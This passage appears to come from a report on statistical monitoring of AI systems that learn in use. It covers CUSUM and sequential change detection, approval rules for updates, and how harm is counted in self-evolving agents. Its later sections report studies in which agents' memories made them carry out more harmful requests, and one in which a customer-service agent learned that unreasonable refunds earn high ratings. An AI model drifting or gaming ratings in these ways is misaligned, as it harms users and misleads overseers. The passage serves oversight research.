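CPO's spikes are an example of a wider problem. After conditions change, a system may keep following a policy suited to the old ones until it has enough experience of the new ones. Suppose a service handles 10,000 interactions and conditions change four times. After each change, 20 of the next 100 interactions are unsafe, and at all other times the rate is 1 in 1,000. The total is about 90 unsafe events, a rate of 0.9%. This meets a limit of 1%, even though people who used the service just after a change faced a 20% risk of an unsafe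 interaction.

The average also depends on how often conditions change. With eight changes instead of four, the total would be about 169 unsafe events and the average 1.7%, even though the system would adapt just as well. The number of unsafe events per change would still be about 20, which makes it a better measure of how safely the system adapts.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes three measures of this kind:

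- early violation: the average share of unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after a change
- tail violation: the same share between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change
- peak risk: the highest share of unsafe steps in any 1,000 consecutive steps

The paper also proposes a way to reduce bursts. The system predicts how much its surroundings are about to change and compares this with the size of past changes from which it recovered safely. If the predicted change is larger, the system penalises risky actions more heavily during learning. A "shield" also lowers the maximum permitted risk and replaces any action that exceeds it.

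Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway while the density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic changed. The table gives unsafe steps per 1,000, with 95% confidence intervals from ten runs.

| Method | Early violation | Tail violation | Peak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 69 ± 7 | 70 ± 5 | 84 ± 4 |
| Learning penalty only | 56 ± 22 | 60 ± 5 | 42 ± 27 |
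| Shield only | 51 ± 12 | 31 ± 6 | 34 ± 17 |
| Both | 44 ± 10 | 40 ± 3 | 54 ± 10 |

The full method had the lowest early violation, but the experiment is weak evidence about bursts. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 changes. The early and tail windows therefore covered much the same conditions, which would explain why the unprotected car's rates in them were almost identical. The rows for the penalty alone and the shield alone also appear to contain an error. In both, peak risk is lower than the average rate in the 1,000-step windows after changes, which should be impossible because peak risk is the highest rate in any 1,000-step window.

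A companion paper, Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), reports larger reductions in the same simulator. Its method, LILAC+, also changes the safety rules to suit the traffic, such as by requiring larger gaps between cars when it predicts dense traffic. The results are averages over 30 runs, with standard deviations.

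| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 ± 15.05 | 177.56 ± 8.87 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 ± 0.09 | 119.48 ± 2.74 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 109.70 ± 1.21 |

Fixed constraints prevented 97% of the violations but lost a third of the reward. LILAC+ prevented about two-thirds of the remaining violations and lost another 8% of the reward. It read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, an advantage a real car would not have.

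LILAC+ also has a safety budget for the whole run, which it divides among the remaining steps. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, the basic allowance is 0.1 per step. If the next 50 steps use none of the budget, the allowance doubles to 0.2, so a calm period can permit more risk later. The method lowers the allowance when it predicts danger, but an unpredicted change could come while the allowance is high. The violation counts do not show whether this happened, because they leave out when each violation occurred.

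## How can a slow decline be caught before the average shows it?

The drifting system causes 1 unsafe event in its first month, and each later month has two more than the month before. Its total after n months is n², so its average to date is n events a month, while the latest month has 2n − 1. The monthly count passes the limit of 10 in month six, with 11 events. The average to date does not reach 10 until month ten, when the system causes 19 events.

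The average lags because it gives the oldest month the same weight as the newest. When the count rises in a straight line, the average to date equals the count halfway through the record, so the lag grows as the record gets longer. A long safe history also lengthens the lag. Suppose the tolerated rate is 10 unsafe events a month, and a system causes 5 a month for five years and then 20 a month. The average takes another 30 months to reach 10, because (60 × 5 + 30 × 20) ÷ 90 = 10, and the system causes 600 unsafe events in those 30 months.

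### Reliability growth

Engineers have the opposite problem when they test a new machine and fix its faults as they find them. The machine gets better, so its average failure rate to date makes it look worse than it now is. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the total number of failures often follows a power of the testing time. With N(t) for the number of failures up to time t,

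N(t) = k × tᵇ

current rate = k × b × tᵇ⁻¹ = b × N(t) ÷ t

The current rate is therefore the average rate multiplied by the exponent b. The machine is improving if b is less than 1 and getting worse if b is more than 1. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* explains that on a graph with logarithmic scales, the average rate is a straight line and the current rate is a parallel line. In the 1970s Larry Crow turned Duane's pattern into a probability model, in which failures occur at random but their expected rate follows the formula. Statistical software still offers this model, and JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026) traces it to a US military handbook of 1981.

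The drifting record fits the formula exactly, with k = 1 and b = 2. Its current rate is always twice its average to date, so an average of 10 at the end of month ten means a current rate of 20. (Month ten has 19 events because the rate was still rising during the month.)

The exponent can also provide an early warning. Whenever the length of a record doubles, the total is multiplied by 2ᵇ. The drifting system has 4 events after two months and 16 after four, so 2ᵇ = 4 and b = 2. The current rate at time t is then 2t, which reaches the limit at the end of month five. Overseers could predict this in month four, two months before the first bad month. But with only 16 events, chance alone could easily move the estimate of b by 0.5 or more in either direction.

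The formula also assumes a steady trend. The oscillating system has 60 events after five months and 100 after ten, which gives b = 0.74 and suggests improvement, but its totals after four and eight months are 40 and 80, which gives b = 1 and suggests no change. The formula doesn't allow for sudden jumps either. A redesign can cause one by adding new kinds of failure, and so could an update to a learning system.

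### Rolling windows

A simpler remedy is a rolling window, which covers only the latest few months, so a safe first year cannot offset a harmful third one. With a three-month window, the limit becomes 30 events. The worst three-month totals are 30 for the steady system, 100 for the early-harm system, 40 for the oscillating system and 51 for the drifting system. The drifting system's three-month total first exceeds the limit in month seven, when it reaches 9 + 11 + 13 = 33 events.

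An average over a recent window also lags, but the lag doesn't grow as the system keeps running. A three-month average reflects the middle month, so it is always about one month out of date.

A shorter window lags less but varies more by chance. Suppose a frozen system's true rate is 10 events a month, and an alarm sounds when the count is more than 50% above the limit. With a one-month window (more than 15 events), chance alone would set off the alarm in about 5% of months. With a three-month window (more than 45 events), that falls to about 0.4%. But the three-month alarm would go off a month later for the drifting system, in month ten instead of month nine.

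### Adding up the excess

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, has no fixed window. It keeps a running sum of the excess over the limit and never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = old sum + this month's count − limit, or 0 if the result is negative

A CUSUM chart uses the same rule that the Lagrangian method uses for its penalty weight, except that a high value sets off an alarm instead of changing the policy. Small excesses add up, which is why JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the chart for small shifts and gradual drift.

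Suppose the alarm sounds when the CUSUM reaches 15. For the drifting system, the CUSUM stays at zero for five months, then rises to 1, 4, 9 and 16, so the alarm sounds in month nine. The ordinary signed sum is still below zero then, because it includes the negative total from the first five months, which the CUSUM discards.

The table shows when different rules would raise an alarm during the ten months.

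| Alarm rule | Steady | Early harm | Oscillating | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly count above 10 | never | month 1 | month 1 | month 6 |
| Three-month total above 30 | never | month 3 | month 3 | month 7 |
| CUSUM of 15 or more | never | month 1 | never | month 9 |
| Average to date above 10 | never | month 1 | month 1 | never |

The average to date is a sensitive alarm early in a run, when one bad month makes up most of the record, but becomes insensitive later. The monthly count looks best in the table only because the steady record has exactly 10 events every month. A real system with a true rate of 10 events a month would have more than 10 in about 42% of months, and overseers would soon start ignoring the alarm.

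The CUSUM misses the oscillating system because each clean month cancels the bad month before it. Lowering the alarm level to 10 would catch that system in the first month. But a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit would then set off a false alarm roughly every year and a half instead of every three years.

### Delay against false alarms

All of these methods have to balance detecting a change quickly against raising false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) defines the usual measures of each. The average run length is the expected time until an alarm when nothing has changed, so longer is better. The detection delay is the expected time from a real change to the alarm, if no false alarm came first.

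CUSUM users often subtract a value halfway between the acceptable level and the level they want to detect. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, they subtract half a standard deviation from each observation's excess over the acceptable level. With an alarm level of five standard deviations, the average run length before a false alarm is 465 observations, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. In standard tables, the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation is about 10 observations. An alarm level of four shortens the delay to about 8 observations but reduces the average run length before a false alarm to 168.

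Saha and Ramdas's method does not require overseers to know in advance what is normal or in which direction the system will change. If the change comes late enough for the method to have learned what is normal, and the average run length is at least A, the delay is at most about

ln(A) ÷ I, where I = (change in the mean)² ÷ (2 × variance)

For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 0.5. An average run length of 1,000 then gives a delay of about 14 observations, and one of a million gives about 28. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore only doubles the delay, while halving the size of the shift quadruples it, from 14 observations to 55. Slow drift is hard to detect because it consists of small changes. The formula also describes a single jump from one level to another, so it does not directly give the delay for a rate that rises gradually from month to month.

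Overseers might prefer a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. This is stricter, since a detector with an average run length of 1,000 will still raise false alarms if it runs for long enough. Saha and Ramdas show that the stricter guarantee adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. It also leaves some chance that the alarm never sounds after a real change.

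The same trade-off arises within a single answer from a chatbot. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the moment when a language model starts making things up as a change to detect, token by token. No detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can have an average delay of less than about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that learned its scores from data was still well above that minimum, taking 11–13 tokens on the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate.

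### Why repeated checks need special tests

Statistical tests can also limit false alarms, but ordinary tests are designed for a single look at the data. Suppose overseers test every month whether a system has become less safe, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with repeated checks using simulated data. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on an average, with a 10% chance of error, and recalculated it as the sample grew from 20 to 1,000. At any single sample size the bound was wrong in about 10% of runs, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above that. Dividing the permitted error among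 all the checks fixes this but makes real changes harder to detect.

One way to catch a slow decline is to use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds designed to be correct at all times simultaneously. Before release, developers use a set of labelled examples to calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate. After release, they keep updating a lower bound on the error rate in use. An alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. If the true increase never exceeds the tolerance, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most a chosen figure, such as 5%, even if someone checks after every interaction.

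The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or covered with a zigzag line. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only the sideways shift consistently set off the alarm, although it probably troubles human readers the least. Uncertainty in the bounds adds to the tolerance. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled examples from before release, it added about 2.5 points to a tolerance of 5.

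Another way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system is over its limit. If the limit is 1% and the stake is fixed, each unsafe interaction might multiply the money by 1.99 and each safe one by 0.99. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 1.99 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who makes fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the system has been over its limit.

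This example also shows that a safe past can weaken a test. On the drifting record, the gambler would lose steadily and have less than a trillionth of a unit left after seven months. The gambler would not come close to recovering that loss in the next three months, which had 15, 17 and 19 events. A new gambler who started with 1 unit in month eight would have about 230 units by the end of month ten.

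### Average risk or current risk

Whether a test catches a slow decline early depends mostly on which risk it examines. When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average risk since release, and their guarantee against false alarms then hinders early detection. On the drifting record, with a tolerated level of 1%, the average never exceeds that level in ten months. A correct test therefore has at least a 95% chance of raising no alarm in that time, even though the system was over its monthly limit from month six.

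*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to models that keep changing in use. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its weights to the inputs it receives, without access to the correct answers. This can help it cope with new conditions, but it can also make it collapse and give the same answer to every input. The monitor doesn't have the correct answers either, so it uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for error. It then tests the average risk of the whole series of models, each on the inputs it handled.

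The alarm sounded within 25 steps on badly corrupted images for every adaptation method tested. It stayed silent on ordinary images, and on satellite photographs where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. The researchers also made a model collapse by setting its learning rate too high, and the monitor detected this soon afterwards. This is encouraging because a collapsed model's uncertainty might have been a useless guide to its errors.

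But the collapse came after only a few steps, when there was little good history to offset it. Suppose a model's error rate is 20%, the tolerance is 20 points, and the error rate then jumps to nearly 100%. The average takes another 300 steps to reach 40% if the jump comes after 900 steps, and another 3,000 if it comes after 9,000. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm, and suggest a guarantee on average run length for such cases.

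*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that also tests average risk but reduces the cost of human labelling. Another model labels most of the outputs as right or wrong, and a small set of human labels corrects for that model's bias. In tests on image classification, a language model and a telecommunications task, this gave more accurate and timely monitoring than earlier methods. It makes the estimate of the average less uncertain, but the average itself still lags behind a decline.

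Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their hypothesis is that the expected loss is within the limit at every step, which becomes false for the drifting system in month six. They use the betting method and adjust the stake to recent results.

Testing current risk does not remove the lag by itself, because the evidence still builds up from the start. Timans and colleagues estimate that the worst-case delay grows with the length of the safe period before the change and shrinks as the violation gets larger. Their formula sets the stake to zero while the estimated risk is below the limit, which prevents the ruinous losses in the gambling example. If the estimate uses the whole history, however, the stake would stay at zero for almost all of the drifting record, and the test would lag as the average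 does. With an estimate based on the last 1,000 interactions, betting would start around month six. Timans and colleagues offer a sliding window for this purpose but warn that it makes the test more sensitive to misleading runs of data.

One experiment compared the methods on a task in which a classifier has to flag unfamiliar images. The share of these images rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. An alarm based on the plain average to date, with no margin for uncertainty, often sounded too early. The betting test kept false alarms under control and was faster than the other methods that did so.

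### Restarting the test

Restarting the test is a more thorough way to keep earlier safe results from masking a decline. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a 5% probability of a false alarm, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 time points. This guarantee is much weaker than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With monthly checks, it could mean a false alarm every 20 months on average. With a check after every interaction, designers would have to set the probability far lower.

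Later methods, called e-detectors, combine the evidence from all the starting points into one number. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), they have become popular because their guarantee on average run length does not require a precise model of normal behaviour, which is rarely available for text or images. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes applying change detection to any score that summarises a model's interactions over time. This could include detecting drift in language-model agents. It adds that an alarm may invalidate earlier safety estimates, so overseers may have to rebuild them for the new conditions.

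*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses a long record of real mortgages to monitor models that predict which borrowers will pay off their loans early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model can underestimate the number of early repayments while remaining just as good at telling which borrowers will make them. Xu tracks the number of early repayments separately from the "slope", which measures how strongly the model's scores relate to who repays early. Similarly, when a chatbot's unsafe events increase, users may be making riskier requests or the system may be handling the same requests worse. Dynamic regret is another way to separate these two causes.

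Xu held back the data from January 2016 to August 2025 until the method was settled. For a model frozen in 2015, a test of the slope that started in January 2016 and never restarted raised no alarm in the whole period. A rule that started a new estimate every month, and raised an alarm when the estimates no longer had any value in common, reported a decline in April 2018. That was month 28, and the rule's guaranteed average run length (the average time to a false alarm) was only 20 months, so the guarantee alone would not make the alarm convincing. Simulations give more reassuring evidence, because when the slope never changed, the rule raised an alarm in fewer than 2% of runs of the same length.

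The test that raised no alarm may not have missed anything, because it checked whether the slope had fallen below 0.646, and the estimate for the whole period was 0.76. The restarting rule checked for any change in the slope. Overseers who restart their tests to catch a decline early will therefore also get alarms for improvements and for changes that leave the system within its limit. Xu's rule reported an improvement in August 2019, for a model that was retrained every year.

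### Updates that each pass their own test

Developers can combine monitoring with a test of every update before release, but a test that compares each version only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a new version passes if it is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. Ten updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass, leaving the system 9 points less accurate.

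Small losses matter more when updates are frequent. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows more than 140 updates a month, so a loss of 0.05 points per update would add up to 7 points in a month. Detecting a 0.05-point loss in any one update could take millions of test cases.

Medical researchers call a slow decline across successive approvals "bio-creep". Regulators can approve a new drug because a trial shows it is not much worse than an existing one, and a later trial can then use the new drug as its standard. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in diagnostic software. They judged each version by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage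 points and at least one improved.

In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing updates that lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every pair of updates lowered both measures. The table shows the average results of 50 runs, each with 200 chances to propose an update.

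| Approval policy | Versions approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Limit the count of bad approvals | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 1.9 | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Comparing each update with the latest version lowered both measures by about 7 points. Much of this loss did not show in the average. Sensitivity under this policy averaged 76.1% over the whole run, less than 3 points below that of the unchanged first version.

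Comparing every update with the first version protects only the original standard. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The first version was poor, so almost any update passed the comparison. This policy approved 43 versions and ended with a sensitivity of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for the policy that used the latest version.

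### Counting bad approvals

Feng and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each update with every version approved so far. They call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier one, and they limit such approvals in two ways. One is a cap on the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of W time points. With an endless window, the strictest choice, each test would use up some of the permitted error until the policy could hardly approve anything. A window of one time point would let errors accumulate. In the simulations, W was 15 and the cap was 0.2.

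The bad approval ratio allows more errors when the manufacturer also delivers real improvements:

bad approval ratio = bad approvals ÷ (1 + new benchmarks)

A new benchmark is an approved version found to be better than the previous benchmark. If a window has two bad approvals and three new benchmarks, the count is 2 and the ratio is 2 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. With no new benchmarks, the ratio is 2. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier to exploit, because a manufacturer could inflate it by switching back and forth between two almost equal versions. Since a version can be made a benchmark by mistake, the policy also limits the share of benchmarks that are no better than the one before.

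As with regret and violation, a ratio can improve while the number of harmful events rises. The ratio suits a product if occasional setbacks are tolerable as long as it improves overall. The count is closer to what overseers want to limit when each bad version could injure patients.

Both policies prevented bio-creep in the simulations but slowed improvement. When every proposed update was much better than the current version, average sensitivity over the run was 79.0% if every update was approved, 77.1% under the policy that compared each update with the latest version, and 75.3% under the policy that limited the number of bad approvals. Sensitivity ended at about 80% in all three cases, so the lower averages came from delays in approving updates.

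The guarantees also assume that patients and data stay the same. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, the policy that limited the count ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, after approving updates that looked good only temporarily. Keeping the first version gave a sensitivity of 77.3%. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that keep their guarantees when the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that automatic approval may never be enough alone, and that experts could do a full review every couple of years.

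### US rules for planned changes

The FDA's 2019 proposal for advance plans, which prompted this research, did not describe a sound rule for approving updates. The agency has since made such plans a regular part of its process. It released its final guidance on 4 December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, considered the most noteworthy difference from the draft to be the title, which was broadened from machine learning to AI in general. The version on the FDA's website dates from August 2025.

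A manufacturer includes a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to market a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that the guidance also sets out what manufacturers must tell users, and when a change still requires a new submission.

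Under this arrangement, the agency reviews the plan instead of each update, so protection against bio-creep depends on which comparisons the plan requires. If each update only has to be within 1 point of the version before it, all ten updates that lose 0.9 points each could go ahead without a new application. If each update also has to be within 2 points of the version the agency reviewed, the third one fails, because the total loss by then is 2.7 points.

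## How is harm counted in language-model agents that learn in use?

Someone has to decide which of a language-model agent's logged conversations and actions were harmful, because the log doesn't include the harm score that a simulator would assign to each step. Researchers have mostly avoided making these judgments by testing agents on harmful requests before and after a period of learning. Such tests are good evidence that learning can make an agent less safe, but they don't measure how much harm it would do while learning.

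### What changes in a deployed agent

Most agents that learn in use keep their weights fixed and change what they store. In older systems, developers wrote the rules for saving and retrieving memories. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems in which the agent itself adds, rewrites, summarises and deletes entries. It warns of two kinds of decline that can occur without an attacker. In semantic drift, repeated summaries distort a fact, so that "managers can approve refunds over $100" might become "refunds over $100 are approved". In procedural drift, the agent keeps reusing a poor way of doing a task. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often either occurs.

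Updating weights from live use is rarer, but Cursor is no longer the only company that does it. The startup Trajectory sells a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's product. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's customers include the legal AI company Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia, and that its founders say people keep control of the training.

Developers' published figures mostly describe usefulness. When Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after real-time training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Neither figure measures harm, since a satisfied user may keep an edit that contains a security flaw. Rare faults can also add up to a large total. Cursor says its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, so a fault in one request per million would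 occur over 400 times a day.

### Safety before and after learning

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent becomes less safe when all its experience comes from harmless tasks. They used two existing frameworks. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of past tasks, and its memory doesn't change afterward. ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons from both failures and successes as the agent works. In both, the agent retrieves the three most relevant entries at each step, and the model's weights never change.

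With Agent Workflow Memory, the web agents learned from 812 tasks on realistic websites, and the household agents learned from 269 harmless chores in a simulated home. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests from three benchmarks: 100 from BrowserART, 657 from the web part of Agent-SafetyBench and 269 from SafeAgentBench, which covers household hazards. The table shows the percentage of these requests the agents carried out before and after learning.

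| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
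| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench. Chance could explain some of the smaller rises, such as Claude's on BrowserART, which amounts to six requests, but probably not the whole pattern. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their absolute rates are weak evidence about current agents.

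These rates apply only to harmful requests, which are probably a small part of ordinary use. If a service handles a million requests and one in 10,000 is harmful, then at GPT-4o's BrowserART rates the agent would carry out 37 of the 100 harmful requests before learning and 50 after.

Memories of harmless tasks describe how to get things done but rarely when to refuse, and this is the more likely cause of the rise. The extra text they add to the agent's instructions does not explain it. In a separate test with ReasoningBank, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with other instructions of about the same length, and each of the five models they tried stayed within 3 points of its original rate on BrowserART.

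Three reviewers examined cases where memory had turned a safe response unsafe. In 39% of Claude's cases on household tasks, memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Those agents had previously been safe only because they failed at the task, like the Safety Gym robot that was safe but useless.

In another experiment, the agents also stored experience from 50 harmful tasks. Memories of refusing such tasks kept the rate of unsafe behaviour down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

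### What two readings leave out

A before-and-after comparison measures the rate of unsafe behavior twice and does not count the harm in between. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 requests a day for 100 days, and both go from handling 0.1% of requests unsafely to 1%. The comparison gives the same result for both, even if one changes after the first day and causes 991 unsafe events while the other changes after day 99 and causes 109.

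Measuring harm at only two points in time can also miss swings. The oscillating system in the four records had 20 events in the first month and none in the tenth, so comparing those months suggests that it has become perfectly safe. Comparing the first month with the ninth suggests that it has not changed at all.

Zhao and colleagues partly filled this gap by retesting the ReasoningBank agents after every 10 web tasks and every 20 household tasks. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed high, so a deployed agent with the same pattern would spend most of its time at the higher rate. In a longer run of over 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

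Other agents decline more suddenly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, coined the term "misevolution" for harmful changes caused by an agent's own learning. When models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. A customer-service agent with a memory, however, stayed stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A comparison of rounds 0 and 50 would have found nothing wrong. But the researchers used only ten test questions at each point, so they could not have detected a small decline before the collapse.

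Shao and colleagues' best-known result shows that the size of a decline in safety depends on what researchers count. After a coding agent had stored lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests on which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The decline therefore looks more than twice as large when measured by refusals (45 points) as when measured by successful attacks (20 points). Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules reduced successful attacks to 13.1%.

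Counting every run that became less safe at any point catches harm that a final test can miss. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used this count for agents that updated themselves ten times in small simulated worlds. With the ordinary check on updates, 30.39% of runs became less safe at some point, compared with 0.43% with the researchers' stricter check. None of the runs with the stricter check was still degraded at the end, so a final test alone would have missed that 0.43%.

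The measure used by Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *SafeCoEvo* comes closest to the cost rate. They gave agents a stream of 1,024 tasks from two safety benchmarks and counted every unsafe outcome, including those that occurred while the system was learning. The model doing the tasks stayed fixed, but a set of safety rules changed after every task. A guard, which is a separate model that checks for risk, was retrained once, after 512 tasks. *SafeCoEvo* reports rates for the first 512 tasks and for the whole stream, so readers can work out the rate for the second half.

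| Safety system | First 512 tasks | Whole stream | Second 512 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| SafeCoEvo without learning | 27.2% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| SHE, an earlier learning system | 28.8% | 24.1% | 19.4% |
| SafeCoEvo, only rules learn | 19.0% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
| SafeCoEvo, rules and guard learn | 19.0% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

The last row assumes the first half was the same as in the row above, because the guard had not yet changed. Over the whole stream, SHE's rate was 6 points higher than the rate of the version in which only the rules learned. In the second half the gap was between 2 and 3 points, so the average overstates how far apart the two systems ended up.

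Learning reduced harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments but increased it in Zhao and colleagues'. One important difference is that Cheng and colleagues' system learned from the benchmark's assessment of whether each task had ended safely, feedback that a live service would seldom have.

### Out of how many?

A rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose an assistant has 100 users, and each has 10 sessions a month. Each session has two tasks, and the assistant sends five messages per task, or 10,000 messages a month in total. Ten of them are unsafe. The table compares a month in which the unsafe messages go to ten different users with a month in which they are all in one session.

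| Share with at least one unsafe message | Ten different users | One session |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tasks | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Sessions | 1% | 0.1% |
| Users | 10% | 1% |

The rate per message is the same in both months, but the share of users affected differs by a factor of ten. The rate per user suits harms that are serious even if they happen once, such as leaking someone's medical history. The rate per task suits agents that work alone for long periods, because their message count depends on how often they happen to report back.

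Studies of learning agents also use other denominators to calculate rates of harm. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) defines a "harmful update rate" as the share of saved updates that later cause unsafe or incorrect behaviour in tests. This rate does not reflect how often an agent uses a harmful update, so an update used a thousand times counts the same as one used once.

| Source | What counts as harm | Out of |
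|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful requests carried out | Harmful test requests |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tasks with an unsafe outcome | All tasks in the stream |
| Duan and colleagues | Runs that became less safe at any point | All runs |
| *When Should Agents Remember?* | Updates that later cause unsafe or incorrect behaviour | All saved updates |

Studies may seem to disagree about whether harmless experience is dangerous because they calculate harm rates over different kinds of tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), a study of agents that save reusable skills, attributes harm to malicious tasks. It covers 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21, retrieved them in 19 and caused harm in a new session in 15. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in new sessions fell from 13.1%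 to 1.5%. But those new sessions consisted of harmless tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested harmful requests. Both results can be true if harmless experience makes an agent more willing to obey a harmful request but seldom leads it to do harm unprompted. Still, *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports failures without an attack, in controlled experiments with neither poisoned memories nor hostile instructions.

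Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and advise against ranking benchmarks by their headline rates, because the events and the opportunities for them differ. They propose a measure for the moment when a saved item gains a more lasting or powerful role, such as when a note about one task becomes a rule for all tasks:

safe promotion rate = promotions that pass the safety test ÷ all promotions

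If an agent promotes 40 items and 38 pass, the rate is 95%. If it promotes none, Chen and colleagues call the rate undefined rather than perfect. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) similarly notes that if a check rejects every update to a robot, the count of harmful updates can be zero even though the robot learns nothing.

### Copies that diverge

When each user's copy learns separately, an average can describe a system that nobody uses. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally busy copies of an assistant. In 990 of them, 0.1% of interactions are unsafe, and in the other ten, 50% are. The average is

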